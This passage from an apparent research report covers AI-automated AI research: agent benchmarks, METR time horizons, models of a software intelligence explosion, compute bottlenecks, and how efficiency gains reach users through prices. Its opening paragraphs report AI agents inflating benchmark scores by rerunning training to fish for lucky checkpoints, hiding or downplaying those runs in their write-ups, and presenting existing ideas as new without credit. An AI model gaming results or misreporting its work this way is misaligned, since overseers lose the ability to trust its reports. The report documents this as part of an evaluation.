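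Both agents made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned these runs only in passing, and Sol's left out its own. Both write-ups also presented existing ideas as new. A laboratory would have to check such work carefully, which would take up some of the time the agents had saved.

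GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI finished its report, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but stopped after several bad results. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original result. The agents therefore had trouble making the idea work even when they had it.

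InnovationEval has so far used only one human invention, SDPO, which is a published success. Nobody knows how many human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would have invented something as good, but most would probably have failed. The test is good evidence that these agents could not reliably produce a strong new method on request, but it does not show that they are worse at this than a typical researcher.

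A second experiment avoids the memory problem by using unpublished research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two papers that were awaiting review. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors, who graded the results, rejected both. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a blog post about the study, argues that people have wrongly taken progress on easily checked tasks as a sign that AI will soon automate research. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may judge an agent harshly when its approach differs from their own.

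### METR's harder tasks

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest assessment of publicly available models, found that time horizons on its mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

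AI models did worse on tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its own researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these failures may not last.

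One likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning is easier on checkable problems, whereas it may take months to learn whether a research direction was good. Developers would need another way to teach AI to choose research directions, or have to hope that the skill develops from practice on checkable work.

These failures do not contradict METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. People at a laboratory can supply ideas and judge results while AI does most of the work in between. Laboratories also have stronger models than the public ones in these tests, and can give them far more computing power. Outsiders have only limited evidence about the acceleration. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz notes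 that six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.5-fold or more in its system card for Opus 5.5. None of this evidence establishes whether one gain would help AI find the next.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

AI has made at least one major discovery about matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a language model's arithmetic. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the power of n that the best possible method would need for very large matrices. Over several decades, mathematicians had reduced the known upper limit on this exponent from 3 to about 2.37. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. In November it released a proof that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has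 an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

The result shows that the agents can have new ideas, even though they have trouble with new training methods. A proof is much easier to check than a training method, because each step is either valid or not, and checking it doesn't require a noisy experiment.

A lower exponent does not necessarily make real chips faster, because it leaves out a constant. Suppose the new method takes c × n^2.25 operations. It beats the ordinary method only if n^0.75 is larger than c. The main weight matrices in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B have sides of at least 16,384 numbers. At that size n^0.75 is about 1,450, so:

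- If c were 1,000, the new method would save about 30% of the multiplications.
- If c were a million, it would save nothing until the matrices were 100 million numbers wide, and storing one of them at two bytes per number would take 20 petabytes.

The earlier methods with exponents near 2.37 have such large constants that nobody uses them in practice. Programmers sometimes use Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which has an exponent of about 2.81, because its constant is small.

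Even a matrix multiplication method with a lower exponent and a small constant might not help much. AI chips contain circuits designed for the ordinary method, and methods that save multiplications usually require extra additions, more data movement and more care with rounding errors. The gain would be smallest in the decode stage, when a model writes its answer, because memory usually limits that stage more than arithmetic does. AlphaEvolve's 23% kernel speedup came from a better rule for dividing the same matrix multiplication into blocks that suited Google's chips, and did not require fewer multiplications.

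## Whether software gains could feed on themselves without new hardware

AI agents can already find some efficiency gains, although people still choose most of the problems. If AI could do all of a laboratory's software research, each gain would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which would then look for the next gain. Software progress could then accelerate without new hardware. It could also slow down, because each gain may be harder to find than the last.

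### The feedback loop

In their 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the loop with a toy example. A laboratory has enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Its first two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows in this case because the work needed for each doubling triples while the workforce only doubles.

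If the work grows by only half each time, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on. Even an endless series of them would take eight months in total.

Progress speeds up if the work less than doubles from one round to the next. Eth and Davidson express this with r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total past research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, and twice as many researchers share it, so:

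length of next doubling = length of last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. If r is 1.3, each takes 15% less time. Starting from a doubling that takes one month, the first five rounds last this many days:

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 41 | 30 | 26 |
| Third | 55 | 30 | 22 |
| Fourth | 74 | 30 | 19 |
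| Fifth | 100 | 30 | 16 |
| Total for a 32-fold gain | 300 | 152 | 113 |

With r at 1.3, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 206 days, so it must stop working before then. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall to zero as software approaches physical limits.

The table also shows that a fading loop can still produce a very fast year. Even with r at 0.7, the same chips become 32 times as useful in ten months. That speed comes mostly from how fast software is improving at the start, while r affects what happens after that. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and they guess that the huge number of AI researchers available after full automation would cut this to a month or two.

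The formula probably exaggerates how abrupt the changes would be, because it assumes that two researchers working side by side achieve twice as much as one. In practice, they duplicate some of each other's work and compete for chips. A later Forethought model assumes that doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of progress by only about 23%. Each software doubling would then take only about 5% less time than the last if r is 1.3, and about 9% more if r is 0.7.

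### Estimating r from human research

Nobody has yet seen AI run this loop alone, so estimates of r come from research by people. If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, then:

r = ln(yearly growth in efficiency) / ln(yearly growth in research effort)

Cunningham and colleagues take both to be threefold a year for language models, which makes r equal to 1. Tadepalli divides a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency by about 2.4-fold growth in laboratories' staff and gets an r of 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52.

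Eth and Davidson give central estimates, mostly from Epoch AI, of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for SAT solvers. They got about 4 for algorithms in general by comparing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. They advise readers to be especially skeptical of that last figure.

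They then raised the estimate to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out most post-training and most new capabilities. But laboratories were buying more chips throughout the period, and some of the progress may have come from the additional experiments those chips made possible. With hardware held fixed, their best guess is 0.5 to 2, a range that includes both a loop that fades quickly and one that accelerates sharply.

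### How the yearly gain changes r

The formula uses logarithms, so large differences in estimates of yearly gains become smaller differences in r. If research effort triples every year, a twofold efficiency gain gives an r of 0.63, a threefold gain gives 1, a tenfold gain gives 2.1 and a 50-fold gain gives 3.6. Anson Ho's range of twofold to 50-fold a year is therefore consistent with almost every outcome under debate.

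Writing for Epoch AI, Ho says that replacing the usual estimate of threefold efficiency gains a year with tenfold should increase estimates of r "several-fold". By the formula, r would roughly double (ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1). It would rise less if research effort has also grown faster than people assumed. Cunningham and colleagues note that, according to OpenAI, the share of its research compute spent on running AI coding tools grew 100-fold in the six months before July 2026. If total research effort were growing fivefold a year, a tenfold annual efficiency gain would imply an r of only 1.4.

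But even doubling r can reverse a conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues model how much a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index must increase research productivity for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself. They find that r × 6.5 × that increase must be greater than 1, where 6.5 is the number of points that a 2.7-fold increase in compute adds. If r is 1, each point must make research about 15% more productive.

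Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point gained by Anthropic's models has raised its engineers' productivity by at most 9%. The engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was unclear. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold improvement would be about 4% a point. They conclude that the loop is getting stronger but has not yet become self-sustaining. However, if software efficiency grows tenfold a year and r is therefore 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7%. A gain of 9% a point would then be enough, but 4% would fall short of either threshold.

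### More researchers or better ones

The usual definition of r treats a better AI researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does per chip on research tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks without running any more AI researchers. A self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough.

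This test requires a return of at least 1. In Tadepalli's main estimate, capability passes easily at 3.45 and efficiency barely passes at 1.07. But the capability figure rests on the strong assumption that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. Each doubling of the horizon would then let AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. In tests of open-ended research, agents have failed at choosing ideas and judging results even when they could do long stretches of engineering, so task length is probably a poor guide to which work still needs people.

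When Tadepalli drew the uncertain numbers at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion. The exercise is more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on the speed of efficiency gains. Among the fifth of cases with the slowest gains, none led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

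### How much progress one year could contain

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden give about a 60% chance that the acceleration would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. A year of progress here means a tenfold increase in effective compute, their estimate of the recent annual gain from hardware and software combined. Software alone would therefore have to increase effective compute more than 1,000-fold in the first case and more than ten-billion-fold in the second.

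Their scenario starts when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AI copies that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in research labour. The stock of chips stays the same, and nobody pauses the work to check that the new systems are safe. Davidson and Houlden then simulate many combinations of three main quantities:

- the initial increase in the speed of software progress, between twofold and 32-fold, with a median of eightfold;
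- the value of r at the start, between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2;
- the room left for improvement before software reaches its limits, between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude.

Davidson and Houlden reach their median for r through a series of adjustments. They start with the 1.4 for image recognition, double it because better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, and raise it to 4 to include post-training. They cut it to 3 because the compute for experiments would no longer grow, then to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains at new scales of hardware. Finally, they reduce it to 1.2 because they expect the remaining gains to be harder to find by the time AI can do all the research.

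Small changes to these adjustments could shift the estimate from an acceleration to a slowdown. The first adjustment, for instance, is a compromise between the factor of 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 alone would lower the final median to about 1.0.

Estimates of the limits on total gains are even more speculative. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person learns with about 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime and assume that the first fully automated researcher would take 10^28 FLOP to train. Matching human learning would therefore save about four orders of magnitude, with an uncertainty range of two to six. They then add four to ten more, since a program could learn from better lessons than any student gets and would not have a brain's physical constraints. The individual gains they list add up to as much as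 14 orders, but they reduce the top of the range, partly because some gains may be counted twice.

These limits affect the speed of the explosion as well as its size, because the model makes r fall steadily as software approaches them. If the limits are close, progress soon slows. Even the most generous limit would not allow 30 years of progress in one year, because that would take about 30 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

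The time needed to train a new AI system matters little in this model. Training can take months, which seems too slow for progress that doubles every few days, but a laboratory can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. Eth and Davidson give the example of a 30-fold gain, which could make training three times as fast and still leave a tenfold gain for improving the AI system. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulations, their forecasts hardly changed.

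### Running short of chips for experiments

A more serious obstacle is that AI researchers would have to share a fixed stock of chips with the experiments that test their ideas. Economists describe this kind of problem with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, here the pace of software progress. K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, and α is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labour grows, so adding labour alone cannot raise output above a ceiling. With equal weights and K fixed at 1, that ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ).

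| ρ | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 10× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 18× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 32× | No ceiling |

Progress can still speed up greatly at first if ρ is negative. With ρ at −0.2, 1,000 times as much labour makes progress ten times as fast. But the loop must eventually slow down, because new ideas keep getting harder to find after adding researchers has stopped helping. Davidson and Houlden assume that ρ is 0, so their forecast does not include this limit.

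Davidson examines this weakness in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the speedup to somewhere between about twofold and 100-fold. He thinks AI research is more flexible than that, and most likely has a ρ between −0.2 and 0. His main reasons are these:

- More efficient software makes experiments cheaper, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them.
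- Economists measured what happens when the ratio of workers to machines changes about twofold, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude.
- Their data cover more workers but not smarter or faster ones. In a survey, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every colleague were as good as the best one.
- Researchers can switch to work that needs few large experiments, such as scaffolds. With AI researchers that think quickly, reorganising a laboratory might take days or weeks instead of years.

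Sceptics have a good answer to the first reason, which is that experiments may be informative only if they are close in size to the largest training runs. Efficiency gains do not increase the number of such experiments if the largest runs keep growing in effective compute. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near the frontier, yet software progress did not slow down. This is his best argument, but progress could also have continued because larger training runs made existing inventions more valuable.

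Davidson also argues that a ceiling below tenfold is implausible, because unlimited superhuman researchers could do so much to design better experiments and stop bad ones early. This argument is mostly intuition, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could increase effective compute by five orders of magnitude in under a year, despite compute bottlenecks. That range includes Ho's 15% for a similar gain, although Ho expects strong bottlenecks.

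### What laboratories' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly how well labour and compute substitute for each other in AI research. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If laboratories responded by buying far more compute per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek and estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, adding labour can raise research output without limit, even when compute is fixed.

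They got opposite answers depending on how they measured the compute input. When they used total research compute, σ was 2.58, equivalent to a ρ of about 0.6, which would mean that compute is not a bottleneck. When they used the number of experiments a laboratory could run at the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

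The data cannot show which of the two versions is correct. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute the laboratories spent on research, so they assumed it was always one third of the compute used for training. That assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, but testing the second version requires measuring that number. By another estimate, OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant for a decade, but nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it did.

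The favourable result also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold. With equal weights, that would still allow a speedup of about 300-fold before the ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

### How much compute past inventions needed

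Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined the bottleneck by adding up the compute used to develop 36 inventions used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. Many took little compute. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, which a single H100 running at 40% of its rated speed could repeat in a little over a day. A quarter of the inventions needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though some of these required many chips for a short test.

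About half of the inventions would have been possible if nobody had been allowed to use more than eight H100s, or more total computation than it took to train GPT-2. That suggests that a large laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could still discover a lot. But the compute used for each invention has grown about 2.5-fold a year, leaving out those that needed almost none. If the trend continues, the typical invention will take about 10^24 FLOP in 2028, which a cluster able to train Grok 4 in 100 days could perform in about five hours.

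The discoveries took more compute than Barnett's study shows, because Barnett could count only published experiments. The count omits failed ideas and many of the later tests that showed whether an invention worked at large scale. Counting inventions also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. On the other hand, the researchers had no strong reason to save compute, and some of them probably used large machines because they had them. The study is good evidence that discovery does not always require frontier-sized experiments, but it does not measure how quickly discoveries would continue without them.

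### Gains that came from larger training runs

Hardware may also have added to past software progress through scale-dependent gains, which grow with the size of training runs. Estimates of r usually attribute those gains to research effort. If training runs had not grown, the same researchers would have appeared less productive.

Ho says that, to his knowledge, no existing model of the explosion explicitly includes this effect. Davidson and Houlden do allow for something close to it when they reduce r from 3 to 1.7. They base the reduction on image recognition, where efficiency doubled every nine months when measured by a method that let hardware grow, but every 16 months when measured at a fixed level of performance, a ratio of 0.56. Forethought's doubling times for language models, about seven months with larger training runs and 13 without, give nearly the same ratio.

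In a rough calculation, this correction nearly cancels the one for faster software progress. If r is 1 with a threefold yearly gain, a tenfold gain raises it to 2.1, and removing the contribution of larger training runs brings it back to about 1.2. After looking into the evidence, Ho considers an explosion less likely than before, but does not think the bottlenecks are strong enough to rule it out.

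### Chips and capabilities since 2023

Recent history provides a weak test, because hardware growth has slowed somewhat while AI has improved faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity was growing about 3.3-fold a year. By November 2026, Epoch AI's figure for the latest year was 2.6-fold. Over a longer period, growth in METR's time horizons sped up. Tadepalli reports that they doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025 (about 3.6-fold a year), but every 131 days counting only from 2023 (about 7-fold a year). METR's latest figure is a doubling about every 3.6 months (about 10-fold a year).

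Time horizons have lengthened faster than they should have if capability depended mainly on the number of chips. This suggests that software, or the way laboratories use their chips, has become more important. It is also consistent with a strengthening feedback loop in which software gains lead to further software gains.

The increase in time horizons is far from proof that software gains could feed on themselves without new hardware, because hardware grew too. Even 2.6-fold growth is fast, and the companies that train the best models can add chips faster than the world as a whole. They can also move chips from one use to another, and a model released this year may depend on chips bought two years ago. Reasoning models use much more compute for each task than earlier models did, so part of the increase in time horizons comes from using more compute when the model runs. METR's tasks are also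 mostly software tasks, for which developers can train models on problems with checkable answers.

This comparison is a poor measure of software progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated that ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. At that rate, effective compute would have to grow about 170-fold each year for the horizon to grow tenfold. If training compute grew only as fast as the stock of chips, software would have to become about 66 times as efficient each year, well above most estimates. More likely, the old relationship between compute and time horizons no longer holds.

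Faster progress also does not show what caused it, since laboratories have hired many more researchers too. Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that the existing data are too weak to settle the matter. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute each team gets, using AI agents as the labour to reduce the cost. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

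## How fast and cheaply a software gain reaches users

A software gain can help a laboratory's own researchers long before it helps anyone else. Copying a program costs almost nothing, but the developer may first have to train a new model, test it and find suitable chips to run it on. This can take from a few days to many months, depending on the type of change.

### From discovery to use

A faster kernel can reach users within days. The operator checks that it gives the right answers, then copies it to a few servers, and to the rest if nothing goes wrong. Finding the kernel used to be the slow part, but Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve cut that work from months to days. A scaffold is just as quick to install, since the model's weights stay the same.

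Chunked prefill, a common change to the software that runs models, lets the same chips produce more output. Arithmetic speed limits the chips when they process a request, and memory speed limits them when they write the answer. With chunked prefill, they write one group of answers while processing the next group of requests, which keeps both arithmetic and memory in use. In Epoch AI's idealised figures for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips serving 870 users, this cuts the time for one round of requests from about 2.2 seconds to 1.3, so the rack produces about two thirds more output.

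A post-training update takes longer. If the original training run took 100 days, an update that used 2% of its compute would take two days on the same chips. An update that used 20%, probably more than the early reasoning models needed, would take 20 days, and one as large as Grok 4's reinforcement learning would take 100. Real runs may take longer, because much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating answers, which chips do less efficiently than ordinary training.

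A new training method helps users only after another full training run. If all of New Carlisle's computing power, equivalent to about 700,000 H100 chips, went into one run at 40% of its rated speed, repeating a run the size of Grok 4's would take about three weeks. With the site's $35 billion cost spread over five years, the run would cost about $400 million, not counting electricity and staff. Few developers would pay that for a 10% saving, so they usually save small gains for the next planned model. A threefold gain would be well worth the price, because matching it with hardware would mean building two more such sites.

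### What can delay a gain

Older chips cannot make full use of every improvement. Developers increasingly store weights as 4-bit numbers, which take a quarter of the memory of 16-bit ones. The trillion weights of Kimi K2.6 fit into 500 gigabytes in this format. A GB200 can also calculate with 4-bit numbers. The older H100 has no circuits for this and must first convert them to a larger format, so it saves memory but does not calculate any faster.

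Long inputs create a second problem, because the chips must keep a record of all the text they have processed. In Epoch AI's example, that record takes about 280 megabytes for a request of 8,000 tokens, so it would take about 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory between them. After loading the weights, they have room for about 500 of the short requests but only about 30 of the long ones, while eight GB200s have room for about 220 long ones. A scaffold that relies on long inputs is therefore much less useful on the older H100s.

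*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the connections between chips, as well as by their arithmetic speed.

Testing adds further delay, because a kernel can pass every official test and still fail on unusual inputs, as one of Amazon's did. New models need broader tests, because further training can change their behaviour in unexpected ways. Developers check them for dangerous abilities and sometimes release them to a small group first. A US framework introduced in 2026 provides for government access to leading models before release, which could also make users wait. A one-month delay holds back a gain of about 10% if software efficiency grows threefold a year, and about 21% if it grows tenfold. The developer can often use the model internally in the meantime.

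Secrecy slows the spread of gains to other laboratories. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that since January the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by four months. Epoch AI puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months. Open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

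These lags measure how long other developers take to reach the same ability, not necessarily how long they take to learn the method, because they may use more compute or distill a better model instead. If a laboratory's methods were four months ahead, it would get 1.4 times as much out of each chip as its rivals at a threefold yearly software gain, and 2.2 times as much at a tenfold gain.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

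Prices are the best public evidence of how quickly gains reach users. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

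The price of reaching a given score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge extra for it, until competitors and better technology drive the price down. If so, part of the fall would come from shrinking profit margins rather than from getting more work out of the chips.

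*The Price of Progress* tries to separate these causes. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the lowest available price per token, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then compared all models with open ones. Any company can run an open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of the chips. If prices fall faster when closed models are included, the difference probably reflects competition. Dividing the fall for open models by the fall in hardware costs leaves the contribution of software. On two of the tests, their results imply this breakdown:

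| Source of the yearly fall in price | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and other commercial effects | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Software | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Total | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The software estimates are similar on both tests, but each has a 90% range from about 1.5-fold to 7- or 8-fold. Tadepalli puts the hardware effect at about 1.3-fold, which would raise the software part to roughly 3.5-fold. If competition and hardware contributed the same factors to Roodman and Bye's 13-fold fall, software would account for a fall of about four- to eightfold.

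The choice of which models to count affects the result more than the hardware figure does. Gundlach and colleagues counted only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. When they included every open model, the price of a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than expected from cheaper hardware alone. They suggest that developers of the other models had different goals, such as speed. Customers can therefore get the threefold gain by switching to the best-value model, but may get little of it if they stay with an older one.

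*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows that users get much of the benefit of falling prices only by switching to new models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the list prices of existing models fell about 7% a year per token. Zhu's price index, which adjusts for the better quality of new models, fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. Half of the index's total fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the data. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

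Zhu's figure is much lower than 13-fold partly because it covers the whole market instead of the cheapest model at each score. It also measures price per token, so it misses savings from models that need fewer tokens. The adjustment for quality is uncertain. The estimated fall in price ranges from about 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold a year, depending on how Zhu handles errors in the test scores and which tests link older models to newer ones.

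A company can have a faster kernel running on its servers within days without lowering anyone's bill. It can keep the saving as profit, give users higher limits or use the freed chips for something else, and in those cases prices reflect the gain late or not at all. *The Price of Progress* found only one price change for an existing closed model.

Prices can also fall without any technical gain. A commenter under Roodman and Bye's article points out that investors cover large losses at AI companies, so users may pay less than the service costs to provide. Another commenter expects the price of finished work to fall much more slowly than the price of reaching a given test score, because the price of finished work includes failed attempts, checking and a person's approval. Zhu found no clear evidence that the price per completed task fell, but had only one measurement of each model's token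 use and had to apply it to earlier months.

### Cheaper AI and busier chips

A threefold efficiency gain frees two thirds of a company's chips only if people use the same amount of AI as before. If they respond to the lower price by using three times as much, it frees none, and if they use five times as much, the company needs more chips than before. Economists call this increase in use a rebound.

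Recent figures are consistent with a strong rebound. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the number of tokens AI companies processed was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity of the world's chips to run a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold. A threefold software gain would raise that capacity growth to about tenfold, so growth in demand would use up the gains from both new chips and better software. The comparison is rough because the token counts mix large and small models, and some software gains let a model finish a task with fewer tokens.

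In the spring, there was still some spare capacity for running AI models. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the world was processing about 5 billion tokens a second, including the text that models read. Nvidia's two newest chip types could have handled all of that with a model like Kimi K2.6 if requests were short or of medium length. Agents need much longer inputs, and with requests of 128,000 tokens, the same chips could generate only 500 million tokens a second. Epoch AI estimated that programmers who use AI every day would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second if they all used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple.

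*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) dated the takeoff in agent use to November 2025 and reported in August 2026 that agents dominated the traffic on commercial AI services. A user can install a scaffold in a day, but agents took about nine months to become dominant. In April 2026, companies' spending on OpenAI's agents overtook their spending on ChatGPT.

Capacity for running agents has also grown 4.6-fold in a year, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) cites an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models.

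Companies are buying more computing power. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion in 2026 on expanding its capacity, and that developers saw usage limits as a sign of a shortage.

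These figures do not show how much of the extra demand came from lower prices. Models also became more capable, so use would probably have grown even at constant prices, and some of the spending went on training. But the figures make it unlikely that efficiency gains are leaving many chips idle. A laboratory that wanted to run a huge number of AI researchers could still divert chips from serving customers, but it would lose the income from those customers. It would lose less if the uses that a gain had encouraged were of low value.

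### What people leave unused

Many people also use only a small part of what existing models can do, which OpenAI calls a capability overhang. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value people, businesses and countries get from them.

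OpenAI counted the reasoning tokens that its models produced for ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who all had access to the same models. A subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median subscriber, and almost three times as many per message. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many as the median subscriber. Among active users of ChatGPT's paid version for companies, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search.

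These figures compare users with one another, so they do not measure how far users are from getting the most a model can do. Using more reasoning also does not always bring more value, since a person who mostly asks for recipes may already get everything they want. OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time, but people whose work is better suited to AI may have more reason to use those features.

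OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* describes the warning as partly advertising and argues that AI may not yet be ready for use everywhere. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks talk of a "capability gap" is a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI lacks "clear product-market fit". On this view, some abilities remain unused because the product does not do what people need, and teaching people to use it better would not help much.

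A capability overhang, unlike a hardware overhang, concerns abilities that users already have access to. Better software can use a hardware overhang without anyone outside the laboratory changing what they do. Reducing a capability overhang requires people to learn new habits and organisations to change how they work, which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect to be the slow part. It also takes more computing power. If median Plus subscribers began to use as much reasoning as those at the 95th percentile, their reasoning would need about seven times as much computing power, leaving fewer chips to run other copies of the model.

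## Whether slowing AI development builds up an overhang

Some people who worry about dangerous AI still oppose pausing its development because they expect a pause to lead to a sudden jump in capability. If a government restricted large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving, laboratories could use all the accumulated improvements once the restriction ended. Researchers and governments would then have less time to deal with each new level of capability than they would under steady progress.

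### A two-year restriction in numbers

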